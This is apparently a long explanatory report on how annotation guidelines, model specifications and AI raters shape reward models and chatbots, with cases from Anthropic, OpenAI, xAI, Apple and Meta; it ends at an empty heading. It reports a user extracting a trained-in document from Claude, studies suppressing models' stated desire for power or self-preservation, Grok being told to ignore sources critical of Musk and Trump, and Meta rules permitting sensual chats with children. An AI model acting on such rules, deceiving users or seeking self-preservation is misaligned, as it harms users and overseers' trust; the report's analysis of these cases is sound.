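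Two further results suggest that guidelines can have effects their writers didn't intend. In a version of the task that involved chance, a question designed to draw attention to one criterion significantly increased people's use of a different one. The researchers also taught ten people to judge paths strictly by points scored. These people followed the rule closely, but the reward functions trained on their answers did worse than those from people without this training. The researchers attribute this to a technical problem with recovering the scoring system from judgments of that kind.

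Grid paths are very different from essays and medical questions, and nine people per question is a very small sample. But the experiment shows that a few words can affect a learned reward, at least in a simple task.

Annotators may even respond to information not meant as instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. The project background that Mercor advises its clients to include could have this effect.

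### How many labels have to change?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied how labels affect reward models, using a much larger preference dataset of 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic. He randomly reversed some of the annotators' choices, trained reward models on the altered data, and measured the average gap between the scores the models gave to preferred and rejected answers. He had to reverse about 16% of the labels to halve this gap in a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and about 33% in a model with 2 billion.

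The Bradley-Terry formula implies that reversing a quarter of the labels at random should at least halve every reward gap. The small model was a little more sensitive to reversed labels than this limit and the larger one was less sensitive, though neither fitted its data perfectly.

Developers could easily miss changes like these. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices fell by less than one percentage point, but it picked a different answer as better in 11% of test pairs. Wu also mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but the bug went unnoticed for months after the data's release.

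When he reversed the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, the reward model lost nearly all its ability to tell good answers from bad, but it kept most of that ability when he reversed the clearest 30%. Instructions also seem to have the most influence on close cases, as the contentious meals suggest.

However, randomly reversing labels does not simulate a new guideline well. Random reversals favour no particular kind of answer, so a reward model can average some of them out. A guideline that favours short answers would shift thousands of labels towards them.

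### Answers from people who have no opinion

Instructions can affect labels most when annotators have no firm view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave very different answers when a survey asked them the same political question again months later. He concluded that they had no opinion and had made up an answer on the spot. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

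Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data contains many non-attitudes. In one of their examples, from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The same annotator rated this exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people also form on the spot but base on real considerations. Another PRISM annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Neutrality can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different side of it each time. In terms of the expectancy formula from survey research, the considerations stayed the same but their weights changed. A guideline that told annotators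 to reward balance would probably have settled how to score the answer.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to the cases selected for inconsistency, and the classification depends on the researchers' reading of each exchange.

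Annotators can each label consistently and still measure different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently every time and pass any check for non-attitudes. Only clearer guidelines or a conversation with the annotators would reveal the problem.

### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result comes from another dataset, introduced in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

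The paper's appendix supports a lower figure. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They drew some panels from all the annotators, some from the more consistent half and some from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure looks like the sum of both results, since 28 out of 150 is just under 18.7%.

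Even 11.3% is probably too high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose prompts to provoke disagreement and aimed to have 64% of them in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A small change in the panel will often reverse a verdict on prompts like these.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency in this part of the study also has a problem. They compared the spread of each annotator's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of randomly chosen ratings by the same person. But each theme can include both mild and serious requests, so someone who carefully rates the mild ones low and the serious ones high may look inconsistent, while someone who gives every self-harm prompt an 80 looks reliable. This could help explain why the half of annotators classed as consistent rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points.

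Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of annotators can change labels on borderline prompts. They acknowledge that it's an open question whether this would change a trained model, because they didn't retrain a reward model.

### Does it matter more who the annotators are?

If removing some annotators changes the verdict, perhaps developers should worry less about instructions and more about whom they hire. Some evidence supports this. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate social media comments as toxic. Guidelines also have no effect on annotators who ignore them. Chiang and Lee told workers that blank submissions would be rejected, yet about 17% of submissions for one task were blank when the study accepted anyone with an approval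 rating above 80%. Among workers with ratings above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%.

However, a person's background predicts little about how they will rate harm. In Li and colleagues' data, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. They caution that their design limits how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between prompts. People can also differ in ways that no questionnaire about age, politics or values would pick up.

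These figures can't show whether annotators or instructions affect labels more, because all 100 annotators had the same instructions. Those instructions were also descriptive. They told annotators to rely on their own values and judgment and gave one example at each end of the scale, which left as much room as possible for personal differences.

Röttger and colleagues' experiment is more useful here because it varied the instructions and assigned annotators to them at random. Pairs of annotators told to go by their feelings disagreed about 26% of the time, compared with about 6% for pairs given detailed guidelines. Who the annotators are matters much more when they use their own judgment than when they follow detailed rules. Whoever writes the guidelines chooses how much to leave to the annotators' judgment, and at OpenAI the researchers who wrote the InstructGPT instructions also chose the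 contractors.

Still, guidelines can't remove all personal differences between annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions designed to counter racial bias in hate-speech labels reduced it but did not eliminate it.

### The missing evidence

The evidence that instructions change labels is stronger than the evidence that those labels change the trained model, at least when annotators sort posts or images into categories. It is weaker for preference data, where the only experiment described above that changed the wording involved paths on a grid. The evidence that labels change the model comes from small classifiers and from reward models with up to 2 billion parameters. For models the size of current chatbots, there is no direct evidence that labels produced under a different guideline lead to a different model.

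Two recent studies come close to testing this question. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant rates news articles under one of six definitions of bias. The definitions cover three concepts, each in a short and a long version, so the researchers can separate the effect of meaning from that of length. But the participants label news, not chatbot answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) uses ratings of chatbot answers to study how raters' backgrounds and technical choices affect a model, but it is designed to give all participants the same definitions.

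Companies are better placed to fill this gap because they revise their guidelines and train new models all the time, but they publish little about it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for decisions such as how to word instructions.

Guideline writers may have more influence over large models than over small ones, though this too is untested. Detailed guidelines produce labels that agree with each other, and a more capable model should be better at learning the rule behind them. The larger models in both Wu's and Parmar and colleagues' experiments were less sensitive to flaws in their data, which might suggest that guidelines affect them less, but Wu's flaws were random errors, which a good model should learn to ignore.

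## What changes when an AI model applies the written rules?

Developers no longer need a person for every judgment. An AI rater responds in seconds and, unlike some of Chiang and Lee's workers, never submits a blank form. However, tendencies from its own training can outweigh the written rule.

### From written rules to training data

The best-known method comes from Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a chatbot prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, then told it to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and to rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI rater chose the better one under another randomly drawn principle. The rater's choices replaced human preference data about harm, while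 people still judged helpfulness. The rest was ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues acknowledged picking the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

Their rater gave each answer a probability of being the better one. When it reasoned step by step first, the probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. This limit greatly weakens a principle's effect on the chatbot. By the formula from the worked example, a chatbot that starts with even odds and is trained on 60% labels would give the favoured answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 84% at β = 0.25. With 97% labels, the figure would be 97% even at β = 1.

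OpenAI's researchers broke the rules into smaller pieces. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) turned a safety policy into short statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgmental". An AI rater estimates the probability p that each statement is true, and the training system adds a weighted sum of these to the ordinary reward r:

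total reward = r + w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + ...

This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. Part of its appeal was that a policy author could change a rule without paying people to relabel everything.

In both methods, the chatbot learns the rules indirectly, from examples and scores. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, teaches it the text of the rules. The developer puts the relevant policy in the prompt and has a model reason about a request, referring to the policy, before it answers. An AI rater that also has the policy selects the best examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts in those examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, the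 developer uses reinforcement learning, again with an AI rater that has the policy.

Other developers write a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI rater check an answer against every item on a weighted list, and used the weighted share of items it met as the reward. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining the possible causes and 2 for plain language. A plainly worded answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but doesn't explain the causes earns 0.7, and an equally plain one that explains the causes but doesn't mention an ambulance earns 0.5. If the rubric's author swaps the 5 and the 3 without changing the wording, the two scores are reversed.

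### How OpenAI and Anthropic use their documents in 2026

Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. If it succeeds, its instructions to human annotators should also follow from the constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the text to create synthetic training data and to rank answers. According to Fortune (2026), Claude still criticises and revises its own answers by these principles during training, as in the 2022 method.

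Some evidence of this comes from outside Anthropic. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. The model had evidently learned the text as well as the behaviour it describes.

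OpenAI is less specific about training. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques, and that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that in October 2026 the company was testing new methods for teaching the values in the latest version of the Model Spec.

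OpenAI has published much more about how an AI rater checks the result. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. The rater, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, and scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times. An answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was grading its own answers, so any preference for its own way of answering would have raised its score.

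Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but that adding short rubrics made the grading more accurate in practice. In one test, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, anything except a single haiku fails. Models such as GPT-5 helped to write the rubrics, and researchers checked them against answers that people had labelled. So even a very long specification needs further instructions before an AI rater applies it as intended, much as human annotators needed Mercor's clarification tracker.

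### Who wrote them, and what do they contain?

Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Contributors include legal, communications and global affairs staff as well as researchers. Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Anthropic also credits other staff and several Claude models.

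OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people, who can point to a clause when a model surprises them. Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude, and explains its reasons at length in the hope that the model will apply them to new cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the difference.

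OpenAI and Anthropic give their models similar instructions on politics. In a 2025 version of the Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, OpenAI told the model to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources "without imposing an editorial stance". Constantin reports that under the current version, the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise be objective. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and by default keep its opinions on contested political issues to itself, as a professional dealing with the public would.

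Neither company defines balance precisely. OpenAI's sentence relies heavily on the words "significant" and "reliable," so a person or a model has to decide which viewpoints and sources qualify.

Both documents also limit how far a model may serve its maker's interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh legal, financial or reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour might cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight. Claude should help a journalist with a critical story about Anthropic if it would help with one about another company.

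The same version of the Model Spec listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. OpenAI says these opening goals should help resolve ambiguity in the rest of the text, though they are not instructions to the model. Concern for the company's reputation could therefore influence the decision in a doubtful case.

### How have the companies revised them?

OpenAI published a first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it often since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes including a new top level of authority and the section on "no other objectives" in September 2025, guidance on delusions and mania that October, rules for users under 18 in December, and further guidance on teenagers in August 2026.

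The version of 29 October 2026 reorganised the text more extensively. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also dropped most of its detailed style rules. Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found that they were similar in practice and that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged.

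He did notice that OpenAI had moved the section on controlling side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, from the top level of authority to one that users can override. Such a move can change what a model should do without changing the rule's wording. According to an AI model he consulted, this one would make no practical difference, because users could already authorise such actions.

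Anthropic has published fewer versions. Its 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version replaced the list with long explanations. Willison counted over 35,000 tokens in it (the words and word fragments that models process), more than ten times the length of the published standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.5.

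### Experiments on specifications

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, tested whether a long document governs a model better than a short one. AI raters first applied principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and this largely stopped models from expressing them. When the raters instead applied a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", the largest models learned to avoid the same faults, though more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

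The writer of a single sentence can change a model's behaviour in areas the sentence never mentions. But the sentence doesn't define what is best for humanity, so the rater has to decide that from what it learned earlier. Shorter rules leave more of these decisions to the rater's training.

Detailed documents have a different weakness because their principles can conflict. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model must put one value above another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. They found principles that contradicted each other, ambiguous passages, and text too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as usual.

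Models from different companies learn from different documents, so some of their disagreement doesn't reflect the quality of any one document. But *Mind the Gap* (2026), summarising the study, notes that models trained against the same specification also diverged. When three AI raters from three companies checked answers against OpenAI's specification, they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.42. Röttger and colleagues' human annotators reached 0.78 with detailed guidelines, but they were labelling ordinary tweets, while the AI raters judged cases chosen for their difficulty.

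An author can settle some disagreements between principles with a single line. The 2025 Model Spec, for example, told the model to default to inaction when two top-level principles conflict. Without such a line, the human annotator or AI model ranking the answers chooses between the principles, though a human can ask the author what to do.

*SpecEval* (2025) measured how closely 16 models from six developers followed such documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's specification. OpenAI's model did worse on avoiding political manipulation, but its models tended to do better on presenting varied political opinions. These models are old, and an average over many clauses can hide a complete failure on one clause. Still, what a company wrote about politics was not enough to predict what its model would do.

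### Does the wording of a rubric change an AI rater's verdict?

AI raters react to features of a rubric that shouldn't matter. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that small changes of wording could substantially alter a rater's judgments, that swapping the order of the answers could reverse its preference, and that reordering the criteria shifted its scores. The order of questions also affected human annotators in Kern and colleagues' experiment.

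Changing how an AI model applies a rubric can reduce the effect of the rubric's wording on scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared scoring methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, on three versions of the same rubric: the original, one with the criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Scores from methods that used the rubric as written tended to shift more than scores from a method that first converted it into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusted the scores.

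Translation is another source of variation. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of AI raters in 25 languages that found low agreement between their verdicts on the same material across languages. A company that translates one rulebook for a worldwide product may in effect be applying different rules in different languages.

A more serious problem is that an AI rater may keep the same verdict even when the rule is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical answers with criteria written by physicians, and reversed the meaning of the criteria. The answers stayed the same, so the verdicts should have flipped, but they did so in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, both families of open models.

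Those figures may make the raters look worse than they are. A verdict has to flip only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one. If "gives the correct dose" becomes "gives an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand, but only a great many imperfect reversals could explain results this low. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* reports further evidence that wording affects verdicts. A program given only the text of a criterion, not the answer, could predict the rater's verdict well above chance, and criteria containing negative words tended to get negative verdicts.

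Clearer rules don't necessarily make AI raters agree with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting rubrics for clarity, without using human labels, brought AI raters closer to each other but no closer to people. A developer who saw the agreement between AI raters rise might wrongly conclude that the guideline worked. The same paper cites evidence that representative examples, added context and judging one criterion at a time tend to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduce it.

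### Do AI raters give the author more power?

Using AI raters removes one check on the people who write the guidelines. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors could question an instruction, apply it half-heartedly, or resign. An AI rater does none of these things, and it applies a revised rule to millions of answers as soon as someone changes the file. Anthropic's constitution says something similar about illegitimate power: people seeking it have usually needed many others to cooperate, and replacing those people with AI could remove a check. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help in such cases, as a soldier or an official might. But Anthropic also trained Claude to refuse, so this check depends on the company it is partly meant to restrain.

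Mistakes become more uniform too. If five annotators each independently have a 20% chance of misreading a rule, a majority will misread it about 6% of the time. Running one AI rater five times, as Guo and Wolfe did, smooths out its random variation, but if the rater misreads the rule, the runs repeat the misreading.

OpenAI's chain of command gives whoever writes the rules more influence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. Writing about an earlier version of the Spec, Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever sets the top-level rules could direct the whole system toward any objective.

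However, a single text is much easier to inspect than the habits of a scattered workforce. Both companies have released their documents for anyone to use, although OpenAI notes that its public version may omit details. Outsiders needed these documents to run the stress tests and compliance audits described above. Testing is also easier with AI raters than with people. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) had five AI raters judge every item under three rubrics and two answer orders, for a total of 30 judgments per item. Collecting as many judgments from people, without showing anyone the same item twice, would take 30 annotators per item.

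The experiments also suggest that guideline authors have less control than the scale of the system implies. If a rater gives the same verdict when a rule is reversed, the rule's author isn't controlling that verdict. But the raters in those tests were often small models. Stronger models may well follow the text more closely, which would give whoever writes it more control.

Until they do, some of the author's power belongs to whoever trains the rater. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the same company writes the rules and trains the rater. Either company could change millions of verdicts by replacing the rater without changing the rules, and nobody could detect this by comparing published versions of the document.

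## Who writes the guidelines inside companies, and what political and commercial influence has been documented?

OpenAI and Anthropic have said in general terms who wrote their published specifications, but instructions for human annotators rarely name an author. Leaked instructions from xAI, Apple, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft include rules with clearly political or commercial content. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how any of these rules changed a model's answers.

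### Who drafts, approves and revises them?

The fullest record of who approved a set of guidelines comes from Meta. Its "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages long, define what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. Reuters obtained the document in 2025, and Global News published the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards. Public policy staff handle a company's relations with governments, so people with that job had a say in what annotators would count as an acceptable answer.

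At other companies, outsiders can learn which contractors receive the guidelines but not who writes them. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* reports that Apple issues guidelines to Transperfect, a translation and data company with about 200 people on the work in Barcelona. Google passes its rules for rating its chatbot, Gemini, to GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Contracting firms also have their own rules. Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, whose workers help train models such as Claude, with sections on medical advice, hate speech and violence. Such a document may fill gaps in a client's instructions.

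Companies often revise their guidelines. Transperfect's president, Phil Shawe, said his firm had received more than 70 updates in a year, or about one every five days. A longer Apple guide, Preference Ranking, went through three versions in about four months. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to September 2024 and version 3.2 to November. Version 3.3 followed on 27 January 2025. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, it has 170 pages, and reviewers use it to score answers on truthfulness, harmfulness and other qualities. A leaked guideline therefore shows the rules at one moment, and annotators may have worked under different ones a week later.

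### xAI and "woke ideology"

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, calls its annotators tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI told them in training documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Under two other principles reported by CBS News, Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

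Tutors of any political persuasion could accept both principles, but somebody has to decide which debates have only one reasonable side. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* gives an example that suggests how xAI's staff decided. Grok had answered that a diversity quota at Disney could help support "meaningful representation", and employees flagged this as a violation of its principles. The claim is mild, and many people on either side of the argument over quotas would accept it as one consideration among several.

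Telling tutors which faults to look for can also slant their labels, even if every fault they find is real. Suppose 10% of Grok's left-leaning answers and 10% of its right-leaning answers are politically biased. Tutors who are watching for "woke ideology" catch 80% of the biased left-leaning answers but only 40% of the biased right-leaning ones. They will mark down 8% of all left-leaning answers and 4% of all right-leaning ones, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn that left-leaning answers are twice as likely to be faulty.

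Musk has stated his aims publicly. Fortune (2023) reports that in December 2022, after a Twitter user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to turn off ChatGPT's "woke settings", Musk replied that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. xAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the report on its tutors. It remains unproved that the tutors' labels moved Grok to the right. In the month the report came out, Fortune (2025) still got the answer "Elon Musk amplifies disinformation" from Grok, but the question was about Musk himself, and the model may not yet have been trained on the labels.

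### Guidelines and system prompts

Much of the public argument about Grok concerns its system prompt, not the tutors' guidelines. A system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes it along with the user's message, so an edit affects the next answer, and the company can undo it just as quickly. An edit to the guidelines affects a model only after annotators have applied it and the company has trained the model on their labels. The effect is then spread across the model's parameters, so the company can't remove it by deleting a line.

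In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Whether or not that account is accurate, a single employee could apparently change how Grok answered the public without anyone else's approval. Doing the same through annotation guidelines would be harder, since hundreds of annotators would read the new rule before it affected the model.

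That July, Grok's answers appeared to move to the right. One user said it had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation to argue that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, told Fortune (2025) that xAI had just changed the system prompt. The same month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. PolitiFact thought Grok's training, including how xAI told it to respond, probably played a part, along with the material it draws on.

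When a model's answers change overnight and the company has not released a new version, an edit to the guidelines can't be the cause. That applies to the tutors' documents too, even though they were already public by then. A slower drift is harder to explain, because companies may change the prompt, the labels and the underlying model within the same few months.

### Apple's revision of March 2025

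In September 2025, Politico reported comparing two sets of guidelines from Transperfect's Barcelona office. Annotators used the first from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the second in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. The comparison below combines accounts from 9to5Mac, AppleInsider and MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025).

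| Subject | 2024 guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful; marked by "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | No definition; discrimination is still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion policies | Not on the list of sensitive topics | On the list, as "controversial" |
| Elections, vaccines, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan | Not listed by name | Listed |
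| A user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical" | Possible discrimination by political affiliation | "Radical" may be inflammatory and stereotype a group |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

AppleInsider explains that a "controversial" label means annotators should look closely at the answer and expect more context and evidence. The label is not an instruction for the model to oppose diversity policies, but it could change which answers annotators prefer. Under the old text, an annotator might have preferred an answer that treated diversity as an obvious good, but with the new text might prefer one that also gives the case against it.

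Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false", and said that it regularly updates the topics it uses to evaluate its models. Shawe said that none of the 70 updates had changed any policy. Neither disputed the edits. Both relied on a distinction between policy and guidelines that makes little difference to an annotator, who has only the guidelines to go by. Kern and colleagues' experiment showed that labels can change even when every definition stays the same, so a company could keep the same principles and still get different labels.

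The timing of the edits is weak evidence of political influence. At 70 updates a year, about a dozen would fall in any two-month period, so Apple was almost certain to revise something soon after the inauguration. MobileSyrup attributes the change on diversity to Trump's executive order against diversity policies. The later federal order against "woke AI" cannot have prompted the edits, because Trump signed it that July.

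AppleInsider regards the revision as routine maintenance and notes that Apple kept its own diversity programmes while the administration was attacking them. Some of the edits fit this reading well, since a company with customers worldwide has reasons to be careful about Kashmir and Taiwan that have little to do with Trump. According to 9to5Mac, the new guidelines also gave annotators more detail on questions about Trump without changing how the model should ultimately treat him.

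Routine maintenance explains the removal of "systemic racism" less well, because a company that only wanted to add current controversies to a list had no need to delete a definition elsewhere in the document. Somebody at Apple may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new administration, or may have thought the old text took sides, and the edits are consistent with either motive. Only an internal message or an account from the person who made the edit could show which it was, and Politico's report, as these outlets describe it, includes neither.

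The commercial content is easier to identify. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says the new guidelines had a category called "Apple Brand Impacts", under which annotators should treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive. AppleInsider adds that annotators had to flag material that might disparage the executives, and considers this neither controversial nor unique to Apple. Such a rule may well be common, but it gives Apple a protection that the guidelines do not obviously give to Samsung. Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude should help with a critical story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another company. The effect of Apple's rule depends on what happens to flagged answers. If Apple only checks them for false statements, users lose nothing, but if accurate criticism also scores badly, the model will learn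 to avoid it.

### Did the old wording lean to the left?

Some readers thought Apple had corrected a bias. Wynne, in *Regarding Apple's AI guidelines shift*, argues that well-meant attempts to prevent harmful content can build a political perspective into a model, and sees the edits "more as a correction than performative alteration". The 2024 definition of intolerance supports this argument. If intolerance is harmful, and a reluctance to embrace diversity is a mark of intolerance, an annotator could reasonably mark down an answer that sets out the case against a company's diversity programme. Many Americans oppose such programmes without wishing harm to anyone.

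However, the 2024 guidelines already protected conservatives in one case, by treating the question about "radical" Trump supporters as possible discrimination. Nobody has published labels from either period, so it isn't known whether annotators marked down conservative answers more often under the old text than under the new one.

Musk presented Grok as an answer to complaints of left-leaning influence. The Decoder reports that Meta hired Robby Starbuck, a right-wing activist, after complaints about "woke AI". No public document shows which of Meta's rules he has changed, if any. His appointment and the xAI documents are evidence of political pressure on companies, but neither establishes that earlier guidelines at OpenAI or Meta told annotators to favour the left. A model can acquire a political slant from the text it first learns from, or from annotators' own opinions, even if the guidelines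 don't call for one.

### Meta's content risk standards

Meta confirmed that the document Reuters obtained was authentic. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and gave a compliment on a shirtless eight-year-old's body as an example of what was acceptable. It prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under this exception, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided they said it was untrue. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, the standards suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish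 instead.

On their own, the general rules in this document seemed fairly strict, but the exceptions and worked examples made it permissive. Parmar and colleagues found that annotators tend to follow examples closely. A public summary of a company's principles could therefore be accurate and still leave out the parts that matter most to an annotator.

Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Other passages that Reuters had flagged were still in place, and Meta declined to release the revised document. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey acknowledged that Meta now called the passage on romantic conversations an error, but found it inexplicable that the standards had included it. The approvers, who included lawyers and an ethicist, may have read the examples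 and accepted them, or they may have approved more than 200 pages without reading every example.

Reuters did not establish why Meta set the limits where it did. According to the standards, acceptable answers are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the standards set a minimum. A low minimum allows more answers that please users, which would suit a company whose income depends on people's attention, but a commercial motive is an inference.

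There is more reason to connect Meta's rules with real behaviour than Apple's. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. But the rules may have either caused the flirting or merely failed to stop it, because a chatbot trained on large amounts of romantic fiction may flirt even when nobody has told annotators to allow it.

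### Google's rules for raters

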